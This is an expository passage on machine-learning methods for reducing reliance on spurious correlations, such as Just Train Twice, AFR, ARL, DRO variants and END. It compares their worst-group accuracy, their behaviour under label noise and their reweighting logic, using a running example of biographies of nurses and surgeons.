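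With α = 0.1, CVaR DRO trains on only the 100 highest-loss biographies out of the thousand. If the model uses only the pronoun and gives the typical occupation a probability of 0.9, these are the 100 bias-conflicting biographies. Training on them alone teaches the model to associate "she" with "surgeon". Once the probability of the typical occupation drops below 0.5, the other 900 biographies have the higher loss, so all the weight switches to them. The objective is lowest at exactly 0.5, where the model ignores the pronoun, but near that point the weight keeps switching between the two groups.

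Something similar happened in the experiments with CVaR DRO. On Waterbirds, with α = 0.2, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the selected images, and at some points the method selected as little as 20% of that group. On CelebA, its precision was slightly higher than that of Just Train Twice, but the best α was so small (0.0085) that it selected only 13% of the blond men. On MultiNLI, the method gave the worst group steadily less weight as training went on.

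Liu and colleagues tested whether the changing selection was the problem by modifying Just Train Twice to replace the error set with the main model's current errors every K epochs. They retuned the other settings for each K.

| Error set on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| updated every 10 epochs | 89.2% | 77.1% |
| updated every 20 epochs | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| updated every 30 epochs | 91.4% | 86.8% |
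| updated every 50 epochs | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| never updated | 93.3% | 86.7% |

Updating the error set frequently clearly does harm. Updating it occasionally may even help a little, but Liu and colleagues give no standard deviations, so a difference of two points could be chance. They leave open why frequent updates do harm. One likely explanation is that the female surgeons leave the error set and lose their extra weight as soon as the main model classifies them correctly, so the pronoun becomes useful for prediction again. With a fixed error set, they keep the extra weight even after the model classifies them correctly.

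### When the weights stop mattering

Repeating an example gives it more weight in the training loss, but a large neural network can often bring the loss on every training example close to zero. When it does, it can fit some examples well without fitting others worse.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relationship. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. (The first figure has an advantage, because it uses majority votes over nine runs.)

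A small example shows why. Suppose we have ten biographies of women, nine of nurses and one of a surgeon, and only the surgeon's contains a typing error. A model gives each biography a score of *a* for the pronoun, plus *b* if the typing error is present. The target is +1 for a nurse and −1 for a surgeon, the loss is the squared error, and we repeat the surgeon's biography λ times.

If the model can't use the typing error, b is zero and a has to be a compromise:

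$$a = \frac{9-\lambda}{9+\lambda}$$

This gives 0.8 at λ = 1 and 0 at λ = 9, so the weights work as intended. If the model can use the typing error, only a = 1 and b = −2 fit all ten biographies perfectly, so training ends there whatever λ is. The next female surgeon, whose biography has no typing error, gets a score of +1, and the model calls her a nurse. With cross-entropy, a and b would keep growing in magnitude, but b/a would still approach −2.

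The weights still affect how the model gets there. If a and b start at zero and λ = 9, the nurses and the surgeon at first pull a in opposite directions with equal force, so only b moves. As the model starts using the typing error to fit the surgeon, the nurses' pull becomes stronger than hers, and a climbs towards 1. Stopping early keeps a near zero. A penalty on large parameters, known as L2 regularization, has a similar effect and makes the final value of a depend on λ. If we add 18(a² + b²) to the total squared error, training ends with a = 0.29 at λ = 1 and a = 0.09 at λ = 9.

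*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of Byrd and Lipton's observation. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to weights that change during training, as they do in BLIND and Learning from Failure. It proves that for a linear model with more parameters than examples and the squared loss, if the training loss goes to zero and the inputs are linearly independent, the final parameters depend only on the starting point and the training inputs and labels. This is because each example moves the parameters only along the direction of its own input, and its weight only determines how far. Only one point reachable this way fits all the examples. In a demonstration on five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, ordinary training, fixed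 weights and Group DRO all ended at the same parameters.

Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide neural networks, assuming also that each example's weight converges to a positive value. They also showed that a small L2 penalty doesn't help. If the regularized network still gets the training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most a constant times √ε. To make a real difference, the penalty has to be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. These theorems assume that training continues indefinitely, and real networks may behave differently from the very wide ones in the theory. But Zhai and colleagues note that on several real-world benchmarks, such methods didn't significantly beat ordinary training even with early stopping.

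Larger models can make the problem worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks of different widths on CelebA, using the true group labels to give all four groups equal weight. The worst-group test error was 25.6% for the narrowest network, which couldn't fit all the training images, and above 60% for the widest, which fitted every one.

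Their explanation is that training favours solutions that require memorizing few examples. In the thousand biographies, a model that relies on the pronoun has to memorize the 100 exceptions. If the rest of the text points to the right occupation 85% of the time, a model that relies on the text has to memorize 150, so training favours the pronoun. Weighting examples doesn't change these counts, but removing examples does. With only 50 biographies left in each group, a model that relies on the pronoun has to memorize 100 of the 200, and one that relies on the text has to memorize 30. On CelebA, the same researchers cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which required group labels and left 3.4% of the images. A large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%.

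The 2019 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues show how much depends on regularization. With the default settings, Group DRO had exactly the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA as ordinary training, 41.1%. With a strong L2 penalty it reached 86.7%, and with early stopping 88.3%. Regularization wasn't enough by itself, because ordinary training with the same measures reached only 37.8% and 25.0%. (Waterbirds was a partial exception, since Group DRO improved on ordinary training by 17 points there even with the default settings.)

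Just Train Twice works under similar conditions. Liu and colleagues chose an L2 penalty 10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. They trained the text models for at most five epochs, whereas in one of Byrd and Lipton's experiments BERT needed more than 100 epochs for the effects of extreme weights to settle. Dropout, a common form of regularization that switches off random parts of the network during training, didn't preserve the effect of the weights in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

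### Retraining only the last layer

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) requires neither a second full training run nor stopping the first one early. Qiu and colleagues start from a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues, which *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) also describes. Ordinarily trained networks often learn both the task-relevant features and the shortcut, but their last layer relies too heavily on the shortcut. Correcting that layer may therefore be enough.

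AFR first sets aside a random 20% of the training data and trains a model on the other 80% until it fits them. The model may memorize these examples, but it can't have memorized the 20% it never saw, and there it still fails on bias-conflicting examples. Each of these held-out examples gets the weight

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where p̂ is the probability the model gives to the correct class and n_y is the number of held-out examples in that class. AFR then retrains only the last layer on the weighted examples, with a penalty for moving far from its original parameters. The weights stay fixed, as in Just Train Twice.

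If p̂ is 0.9 for a female nurse and 0.1 for a female surgeon, the surgeon counts e^{0.8γ} times as much, which is nine times at γ = 2.75. On Waterbirds, γ = 4.4 gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight. The exact formula makes little difference, since the factor from focal loss, (1 − p̂)^γ, gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 90.4% for the exponential. Even γ = 0, which corrects only for class size, did much better than ordinary training on Waterbirds, which is more evidence that class imbalance is part of the problem there.

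On average, AFR took 6% longer than ordinary training, and Just Train Twice took 205% longer. Just Train Twice more than doubles the training time because its first model learns slowly under strong regularization and the copies of misclassified examples lengthen every epoch of the second run. By the reconstruction above, the enlarged Waterbirds training set is about six times the size of the original.

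The table gives average and worst-group accuracy in percent. The chest X-ray task is to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut is the source of the image.

| Dataset | Just Train Twice | AFR |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.3 / 86.7 | 94.2 / 90.4 |
| CelebA | 88.0 / 81.1 | 91.3 / 82.0 |
| MultiNLI | 78.6 / 72.6 | 81.4 / 73.4 |
| CivilComments | 91.1 / 69.3 | 89.8 / 68.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 64.2 / 52.3 | 70.1 / 56.0 |

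AFR is better on every dataset except CivilComments, although most of its advantages in worst-group accuracy are small. On the X-rays, both methods far exceed ordinary training's worst-group accuracy of 4.4%, but their average accuracy is at least 25 points lower. AFR also seems safer than Learning from Failure when there may be no shortcut. On the undistorted CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no known shortcut, AFR's average accuracy was 94.9%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training.

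AFR and Just Train Twice share a limit that shows up on CelebA. Blond men are the worst group, but the model also does poorly on blond women, who outnumber them about 16 to 1. Weights based on the model's mistakes therefore go mostly to the women. With a low γ the men get too little weight, and with a high γ the women get so much that accuracy falls for people with other hair colours. When Qiu and colleagues used the true groups to set balanced weights, retraining the last layer reached 86% instead of 82%. They then trained a neural network to find the most balanced weights it could using only the first model's predictions and the class labels. It couldn't balance the groups either, because the predictions don't contain enough information to separate the blond men from the blond women.

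## Predictable errors: whether to lower their weight or raise it

Just Train Twice repeats every error the same number of times, even though a second model may be able to predict some errors and not others. BLIND and adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) both make such predictions. BLIND lowers the weight of any example whose outcome its detector predicts correctly, whether the main model succeeds or fails. ARL trains a second model to find the kinds of example on which the main model does badly, and raises their weight. Both reduce the relative weight of predictable successes, so they have opposite effects only on predictable failures. The arguments for raising the weight of these failures are stronger, but the experimental evidence is indirect.

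### Why a predictable outcome might be a bad sign

Orgad and Belinkov argue that if the success detector is right about an example, the main model has made a "shallow decision". If a single linear layer can predict, without being given the task label, whether the model will succeed, something simple in the text has probably determined the outcome. A model that used the whole biography would succeed or fail for many different reasons, too many for a linear layer to capture.

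The argument applies to failures too. A model that reliably fails on one recognizable kind of text is probably applying a simple rule where it doesn't hold. Extra weight on those texts might only teach it the opposite rule, as when too much weight on the female surgeons turns "she" into a sign of a surgeon. Orgad and Belinkov also tried lowering the weight of predictable successes only. They reported that this was less effective but gave no figures.

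All this assumes that simple features are suspect. Orgad and Belinkov take support for that from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, who define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label. With two classes, this means

$$P(y=1 \mid x_i = 1) = 0.5 \quad\text{for every feature } x_i$$

where a feature might be the presence of a particular word. Gardner and colleagues argue that complex language tasks are competency problems. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear after "not" or in a sarcastic remark, and works out the meaning from the context. On this view, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious.

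One of their experiments fits BLIND's approach well. They examined a subset of SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, that earlier researchers had called ambiguous because a model's confidence in the correct answer varied a lot during training. The subset excludes examples that the model consistently gets right or consistently gets wrong. Far fewer words correlated with the label in this subset than in a random sample of the same size.

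### When the simple feature is the right one

Gardner and colleagues themselves limit the claim. They accept that a system built only to classify reviews accurately should make use of "amazing", and object to it only in a test of language understanding. They measure how far a word departs from their ideal with

$$z = \frac{\hat p - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

where n is the number of texts that contain the word and p̂ is the share of those texts with a given label. In the thousand biographies, "she" appears in 500 texts, of which 90% are about nurses, so z is 17.9. If the word "surgery" appeared in 450 of the surgeons' biographies and 50 of the nurses', it would have exactly the same score. The test can't tell a shortcut from a good clue.

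*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows why how well a word predicts the label isn't enough to determine whether the correlation will hold on new data. In its example, reviewers usually like pizza and dislike sushi. A parameter α sets how strong this preference is, and the share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2, or 90% when α is 0.8. "Pizza" and "amazing" then both predict a positive review. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation between "pizza" and positive reviews is likely to fail with new reviewers.

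For every word in his example to be uninformative, reviewers would also have to use negation exactly half the time, so that "wasn't disappointing" was as common as "was delicious". Eisenstein concludes that nearly all features correlate with the label, and that deciding which correlations are harmful requires knowledge of the task, which a success detector doesn't use. A biography may be easy to classify because it clearly describes someone performing heart operations, and BLIND would lower its weight just as it would if the model had relied on the pronoun.

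There is another gap in the argument. Gardner and colleagues discuss features that predict the label, but BLIND's detector looks for features that predict success. In the thousand biographies, the pronoun predicts the occupation but not the model's success, so the detector needs the rest of the text to predict a failure. With only two occupations, predicting that "nurse" is wrong amounts to predicting "surgeon". So a detector that could pick out the female surgeons would have found information in their biographies that the main model wasn't using. That is a reason to give these biographies more weight, since the main model could learn from them. (With 28 occupations the inference is weaker, because knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal the right one.)

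### How ARL finds regions of error

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train the main model h and a second model, the adversary, in alternation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\;\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here w_i is the weight that the adversary gives to example i. The main model's parameters θ change to reduce the weighted loss, and the adversary's parameters φ change to increase it. The adversary receives both the input and the task label, and outputs a number f_i between 0 and 1 for each example. The weight is

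$$w_i = 1 + \frac{n f_i}{f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_n}$$

The 1 in each weight keeps every example in training. Dividing by the sum fixes the average weight at 2, so the adversary can raise some weights only by lowering others. Without this limit, it could increase the loss indefinitely by raising every weight. With it, the adversary does best by giving a high f to the kinds of example that have a high loss.

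Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear adversary worked best on the small datasets in their experiments. Such an adversary can only raise the weight of broad regions, such as high earners with little education. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of their paper asked whether a more complex adversary would simply pick out outliers. In their reply, they agreed that this was a risk and suggested checking for it by inspecting the distribution of the weights.

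In the thousand biographies, a linear adversary can use the pronoun and the label to isolate the female surgeons or the male nurses, but not both at once, for the same reason that BLIND's linear detector can't detect a mismatch between two features. If f is 1 for the 50 female surgeons and practically 0 for everyone else, each female surgeon has a weight of 21 and each male nurse a weight of 1. Once the main model improves on the female surgeons, the adversary can raise the male nurses' weights instead, but the weights might then keep switching between the two groups, as they can with CVaR DRO.

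### Why not weight all large errors?

ARL responds to an earlier method that raises the weight of every large loss, predictable or not. That method comes from *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018), which studies systems that learn from their own users. If a speech recognizer works badly for people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it. The next version then has less of their speech to learn from and works even worse for them. In one simulation, two groups began at equal size and with similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds of ordinary training one had almost disappeared from the data.

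Their method, a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\ell(\theta;Z)-\eta\big)_+^2\Big]$$

where Z is a training example and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. Examples with a loss below the threshold η therefore have no effect, and the others get a weight proportional to the amount by which they exceed it. As with CVaR DRO, a suitable setting limits the average loss of every group above a chosen size.

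Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on an autocomplete system for tweets in African American and Standard American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets using the system, then used their answers to simulate how the user population would change. For African American English, the minority dialect, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English.

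The weakness is that a single strange example can have a very large loss. With η = 0.5, a female surgeon's biography with a loss of 2.3 gets a weight proportional to 1.8, while a garbled biography with a loss of 6 gets three times as much. Lahoti and colleagues argue that errors worth correcting tend to cluster in regions a simple model can describe, because membership of a protected group is usually correlated with the other features and the label. Outliers are scattered, so a linear adversary can't easily single them out. Wrong labels can still mislead both methods.

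### ARL's results on three datasets

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on tables of personal data: Adult (whether someone earns more than $50,000), LSAC (whether a law student passes the bar exam) and COMPAS (whether a defendant is rearrested within two years). They removed race and sex from the inputs and did not use them to choose the settings. Each score is an AUC (also called AUROC; random guessing scores 0.5) averaged over ten runs.

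| Dataset | Method | Overall | Worst group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | ordinary training | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| Adult | DRO | 0.899 | 0.869 | 0.933 |
| Adult | ARL | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.942 |
| LSAC | ordinary training | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.824 |
| LSAC | DRO | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| LSAC | ARL | 0.823 | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS | ordinary training | 0.748 | 0.674 | 0.774 |
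| COMPAS | DRO | 0.699 | 0.616 | 0.704 |
| COMPAS | ARL | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.785 |

The DRO rows are for the version with η tuned for overall AUC. With the tuning procedure that Hashimoto and colleagues recommend, DRO did worse in every column.

ARL improved on ordinary training in all three columns for Adult and LSAC. On COMPAS, the worst group's score fell by 1.6 points, although the paper's text describes this as no notable difference. The comparison with DRO isn't entirely fair, because Hashimoto and colleagues had warned that their method was unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, admissions and criminal justice. But DRO also did badly in a later comparison, *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024), where it was usually the worst method. That paper attributes this to the small size of the groups DRO had to protect.

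The gap between groups can grow even when the worst-group score improves. On Adult, ordinary training gave men and women the same AUC, 0.882. ARL raised it to 0.885 for men and 0.930 for women, a gap of 4.5 points. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, notes that improving the worst case doesn't guarantee better results on measures that compare groups, though some studies have found improvements on both. BLIND's main results are mostly about differences between groups, so it is hard to compare BLIND with ARL from their published figures.

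### What the adversary learned

On Adult, most of ARL's weights were close to either 1 or 4. Since the weights have to average 2, about a third of the examples must have had weights near 4. This group included both misclassified people and high earners whom the model classified correctly. High earners make up 23% of the data, so they probably account for more than two thirds of the group. The adversary had largely learned to raise the weight of the rarer class, much as Just Train Twice did on CivilComments.

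Other results support this. For Black women, the smallest group in Adult, ordinary training scored 0.875. Weights based on the true groups raised this only to 0.883, but weights based on group and class together raised it to 0.932, most of the way to ARL's 0.942. The comparison doesn't include weights based on class alone, so it doesn't show how much an adversary adds to simple class balancing.

Giving the adversary the task label also seems to help, at least on Adult. When Lahoti and colleagues gave an adversary only race and sex, the score for Black women was 0.879, and adding the label raised it to 0.907. On LSAC, the label made almost no difference for the smallest group (0.846 without it, 0.845 with it). They didn't test an adversary with the other features and no label, which would have been the closest match to BLIND's detector.

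To explain the failure on COMPAS, they trained a linear model to guess race and sex from the other features and the label:

| Dataset | Race guessed correctly | Sex guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90% | 84% |
| LSAC | 94% | 58% |
| COMPAS | 61% | 78% |

Lahoti and colleagues conclude that the groups are identifiable in Adult and LSAC but less so in COMPAS. The figures don't establish this. In Adult, about 90% of the people recorded as White or Black are White, so always guessing "White" would be right that often. Sex is also easier to guess in COMPAS than in LSAC, where ARL did help. They also suspect noisy labels. One reviewer found it worrying that the method couldn't identify race in criminal justice data, where prior records and arrests are known to reflect racial bias. The NeurIPS meta-review called a clear explanation critically important.

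### A better detector in the thousand biographies

Suppose the main model still uses only the pronoun, and a detector assigns a failure probability of 0.8 to each of the model's 100 failures and about 0.02 to each of its 900 successes. The detector's average prediction then matches the true failure rate of 10%. The table compares this detector with one that predicts the overall rate for every example and with a perfect one. The BLIND columns use γ = 1, and the ARL columns use the detector's failure probability as f.

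| What the detector knows | BLIND, successes | BLIND, failures | ARL, successes | ARL, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the success rate | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| predicts failures at 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 9 |
| perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

As the detector improves, BLIND's weight on the failures falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and then to zero, while ARL's rises from 2 to 9 and then to 11. With ARL's formula, the detector's improvement alone raises female surgeons' share of the women's total weight from 10% to 45% and then 55%, so the pronoun becomes almost useless as a shortcut.

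BLIND gets no such benefit. The female surgeons and female nurses have equal total weight in both rows (45 each in the first, 10 each in the second), so the better detector only makes all the weights smaller. A perfect detector stops training altogether and leaves 100 errors uncorrected.

The difference matters more when there are several kinds of error. Suppose the model also misclassifies a few garbled biographies, and the detector predicts only a 0.1 probability that the model will fail on each. Under BLIND, a garbled biography has a weight of 0.9 and a female surgeon's has 0.2. Under ARL's formula, the weights are about 2 and 9. BLIND thus gives more weight to the irregular errors than to the ones the shortcut causes.

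This counts against Orgad and Belinkov's suggestion that a stronger detector might remove more bias. They noticed that the demographics detector, which worked better, also lowered the weight of many failures that the success detector missed (with BERT, 55% of all failures on tweets and 66% on biographies). But the demographics detector lowers the weight of both female nurses and female surgeons, so its better results don't show that lowering the weight of failures helps. BLIND's detector predicts at most about a third of the failures, which limits the harm, and a stronger one could make BLIND worse.

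### Correcting the predictions directly

A third way to use a model that predicts errors is to change the main model's answers without changing its training. If there are only two occupations and a detector correctly predicts that the answer "nurse" is wrong, the answer should be "surgeon". In the example, reversing every answer with a predicted failure probability above 0.5 would correct all 100 errors.

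Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, turn this idea into a repeated procedure. A simple model, the auditor, learns to predict the residual f(x) − y, the difference between the main model's predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1), on a small separate dataset. If the auditor's prediction h correlates with the actual residual by more than a set amount, the procedure updates

$$f_{t+1}(x) \propto e^{-\eta h(x)}\, f_t(x)$$

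Here η is the step size. The update lowers the probability where it was too high and raises it where it was too low. The procedure then audits the new predictions and stops when the auditor finds nothing more. It needs only the main model's outputs, so a customer could apply it to a commercial system.

Kim and colleagues tested the auditing method on a classifier that tells men from women in photographs. On a set of faces balanced by skin colour and gender, the classifier misclassified 39.8% of dark-skinned women. After auditing on 855 images without skin colour labels, that error fell to 12.5% and overall error fell from 9.9% to 3.9%, though the error for men rose from 0.4% to 1.8%. The auditor's first correction mainly affected women in general, and its second mainly affected dark-skinned women.

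The auditor's input affected the result. The 12.5% error came from an auditor that used features from a separate network, trained to compress and reconstruct faces. Auditors that used the classifier's own last two layers left errors of 13.6% and 17.0%. Kim and colleagues suggest that a network trained only for its task may discard information about groups. BLIND's detector also depends on the main model's features, so it may miss some errors for the same reason.

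### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could first check which failures are predictable. They could train BLIND's detector on the tweets with the planted link between dialect and emotion, then apply it to held-out tweets with the same link, where memorization can't help. Using dialect labels only for this analysis, they would compare the share of bias-conflicting tweets in two groups, the failures the detector predicts and the failures it misses. A higher share among the predicted failures would mean that BLIND lowers the weight of the tweets most useful for correcting the bias.

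The second step would be to train the main model under three rules that differ only in how they weight predictable failures. One would lower their weight, one would raise it, and one would give all failures the same weight. The total weight of failures should be the same under every rule, and so should that of successes, because otherwise a rule could perform better simply by giving errors more weight overall. Each rule should also be tested with detectors of increasing strength, from one that always outputs the success rate to a network with several layers. If Orgad and Belinkov are right, lowering the weight of predictable failures should reduce bias more as the detector improves. If ARL's reasoning applies to text, raising their weight should have that effect, at least until the detector becomes flexible enough to pick out individual outliers.

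## When the errors are wrong labels or hard cases

If some training labels are wrong, the first model's errors include mislabeled examples as well as the people for whom the shortcut fails, and the extra weight teaches the main model those wrong labels. In the thousand biographies, when 10% of the labels are randomly wrong, mislabeled examples make up half of the error set. In experiments with 10% or 20% label noise, some methods did worse than guessing. The methods that performed best either select examples without relying on their recorded labels or compare them with a small set of trusted examples.

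### How wrong labels fill the error set

A model that uses only the pronoun can't distinguish the biography of a female nurse mislabeled as a surgeon from that of an actual female surgeon. It gives the label "surgeon" a probability of 0.1 in both cases, so both biographies are in the error set with the same loss.

Let m be the share of bias-conflicting examples, and suppose random noise flips a share e of the labels in a two-class task. The last column gives the counts for the thousand biographies when e = 10%.

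| True kind of example | Recorded label | Share of the data | In the error set | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bias-aligned | right | (1 − e)(1 − m) | no | 810 |
| bias-aligned | wrong | e(1 − m) | yes | 90 |
| bias-conflicting | right | (1 − e)m | yes | 90 |
| bias-conflicting | wrong | em | no | 10 |

The mislabeled share of the error set is therefore

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)m}$$

With m = 10%, mislabeled examples make up 50% of the error set at 10% noise and 69% at 20% noise. The rarer the bias-conflicting examples, the less noise it takes to reach the same share. Bias-conflicting examples make up 5% of the Waterbirds training set, so if the first model used only the background, its error set would be 68% mislabeled at 10% noise and 89% at 30%.

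Just Train Twice then repeats these misclassified examples in the training data. With λ = 9 and 10% noise, wrong labels carry 820 of the total weight of 2,440, or about 34%. Their share is higher among the bias-aligned biographies, where the 810 right labels and the 90 wrong ones each have a total weight of 810, so the weighted data no longer favour the right occupation for female nurses and male surgeons. If the noise rate e is high enough that λe exceeds 1 − e, the wrong labels in this group outweigh the right ones. At 20% noise they have a weight of 1,620 against 720, and the main model can lower its loss by learning to call female nurses surgeons.

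### What noise did to the methods

*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) randomly flipped training labels in Waterbirds and CelebA. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did the same to test other methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The Group DRO and AFR figures come from the 2026 paper, and the rest come from the 2022 paper.

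| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ordinary training | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| Waterbirds | Learning from Failure | 71.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 66.0 |
| Waterbirds | Just Train Twice | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Waterbirds | AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| CelebA | ordinary training | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
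| CelebA | Learning from Failure | 78.8 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| CelebA | Just Train Twice | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
| CelebA | AFR | 80.9 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 58.8 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |

Accuracy with ordinary training hardly changed, but Just Train Twice's average accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 10.7% at 30% noise. Reversing every answer would have made it right 89.3% of the time, as we would expect if wrong labels outweighed right ones. With the λ of 100 that Liu and colleagues used on this dataset, the reversal should start at about 1% noise, yet average accuracy at 10% noise was still 67%. The first model may have memorized some of the wrong labels, which would keep those examples out of the error set.

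Learning from Failure collapsed on CelebA at 10% noise, even though its first model uses a loss designed for noisy labels. The first model doesn't fit the wrong labels, so mislabeled examples get a high weight in the main model's training. In the earlier worked example, a female nurse recorded as a surgeon would have a weight of 0.79, not far below the female surgeon's 0.93. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) likewise argues that a noise-robust loss can't protect methods that build an error set. Learning from Failure was stable on Waterbirds, but it started only two points above ordinary training, so it had little advantage to lose.

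Group labels didn't protect Group DRO from label noise. Each group depends partly on the recorded class, so a mislabeled landbird on land counts as a waterbird on land. If the recorded labels determine the groups, 10% noise moves about 350 landbirds into that group and leaves about 50 real waterbirds in it.

AFR, which retrains only the last layer with more weight on low-confidence examples, lost much less accuracy on CivilComments, where its worst-group accuracy fell from 66.2% to 63.3% at 30% noise. According to Jo and colleagues, this was because nearly equal weights did best on the validation data, so AFR did little more than balance the classes. Balancing was enough on CivilComments because toxic comments are rare in every group.

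Lahoti and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect ARL, whose adversary raises the weight of regions with many errors. They flipped an increasing share of the labels in the Adult dataset and measured AUC for women on a clean test set. AUC fell for both ARL and DRO, and the two were nearly equal until about 20% of the labels were wrong. Beyond that, DRO's AUC fell much further. The researchers had set DRO to protect any group of at least 20% of the data, so past that point the mislabeled examples alone could make up the worst-off group.

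ARL was meant to avoid scattered outliers, but its adversary receives the recorded label. The adversary can therefore single out people who look like low earners but are labeled "high earner". With enough label noise, most of those people are mislabeled.

### Ignoring the largest losses

One response is to discard the most extreme examples. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) drop the fraction ε of each batch with the highest loss and apply DRO to the rest. To show that outliers were the problem, they removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in COMPAS in five rounds, each time taking the 200 with the highest loss. DRO had been erratic and worse than ordinary training, but after the removal it became accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO deteriorated again, while ordinary training barely changed.

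On CelebA, dropping the largest losses raised the worst-group accuracy of CVaR DRO from 66.4% to 72.2%. The version of DRO that Hashimoto and colleagues use gained only 0.6 points.

But rare groups have large losses too. In one CelebA experiment, ε = 0.005 worked best and larger values lowered worst-group accuracy. Zhai and colleagues suspect that 0.5% is close to the dataset's real noise rate. Larger values may also discard the people the method should help, since 1% of the training set is 1,628 photographs and only 1,387 show blond men. In the thousand biographies, the mislabeled and bias-conflicting errors have identical losses, so no choice of ε could separate them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and that its filtering can fail even when estimating a mean from contaminated data.

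### Three kinds of high-loss example

A high loss can have at least three causes, and each calls for a different response:

- **Wrong label.** A nurse is on record as a surgeon. The label needs correcting, or the example should lose its weight.
- **Ambiguous or rare content.** An operating-room nurse's biography may read much like a surgeon's, and a surgeon may write mostly about sailing. Extra weight may help with unusual cases, but it can't supply information that the text lacks.
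- **Conflict with the shortcut.** A female surgeon has the right label and a clear biography, but the model goes by the pronoun. This is the example that should gain weight.

In *LiLAW*, Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) sort examples by the model's probability for the recorded label and its highest probability for any class. They call an example moderate if no class gets a high probability, and hard if a class other than the recorded one does. This can separate out ambiguous examples, but a female surgeon and a mislabeled female nurse both count as hard.

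Many flagged examples don't conflict with the shortcut. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags training images for which a fully trained model's classification is fragile. On Waterbirds without added noise, it found 70.4% of the bias-conflicting images, but 293 of the 462 images it flagged were bias-aligned.

Oh and colleagues' method, END, selects examples by uncertainty instead of loss. Uncertainty depends on how the model spreads its probability over the classes, not on the recorded label. Suppose a model uses both the pronoun and the text, and each clue alone would give it 90% confidence. For a female nurse, the clues agree, and the model gives "nurse" a probability of about 0.99. For a female surgeon, they cancel out, and "surgeon" gets 0.5. If a female nurse is wrongly recorded as a surgeon, the model still gives "nurse" about 0.99, so END doesn't select her.

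This requires a different first model from the one in Learning from Failure. A model that used only the pronoun would make equally uncertain predictions for everyone, so END's first model has to learn some of the task without memorizing wrong labels. Oh and colleagues train it with a noise-robust loss and a penalty for overconfidence, and average its predictions from several points in training. They then train the main model on the full data, repeating the examples for which the first model's predictions are most uncertain.

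At 30% noise on Waterbirds, up to 30% of the selected images were bias-conflicting, compared with 5% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy was 81.8%, almost the same as the 82.8% without added noise. The rest of the selection probably includes many ambiguous images, since those make a model uncertain too.

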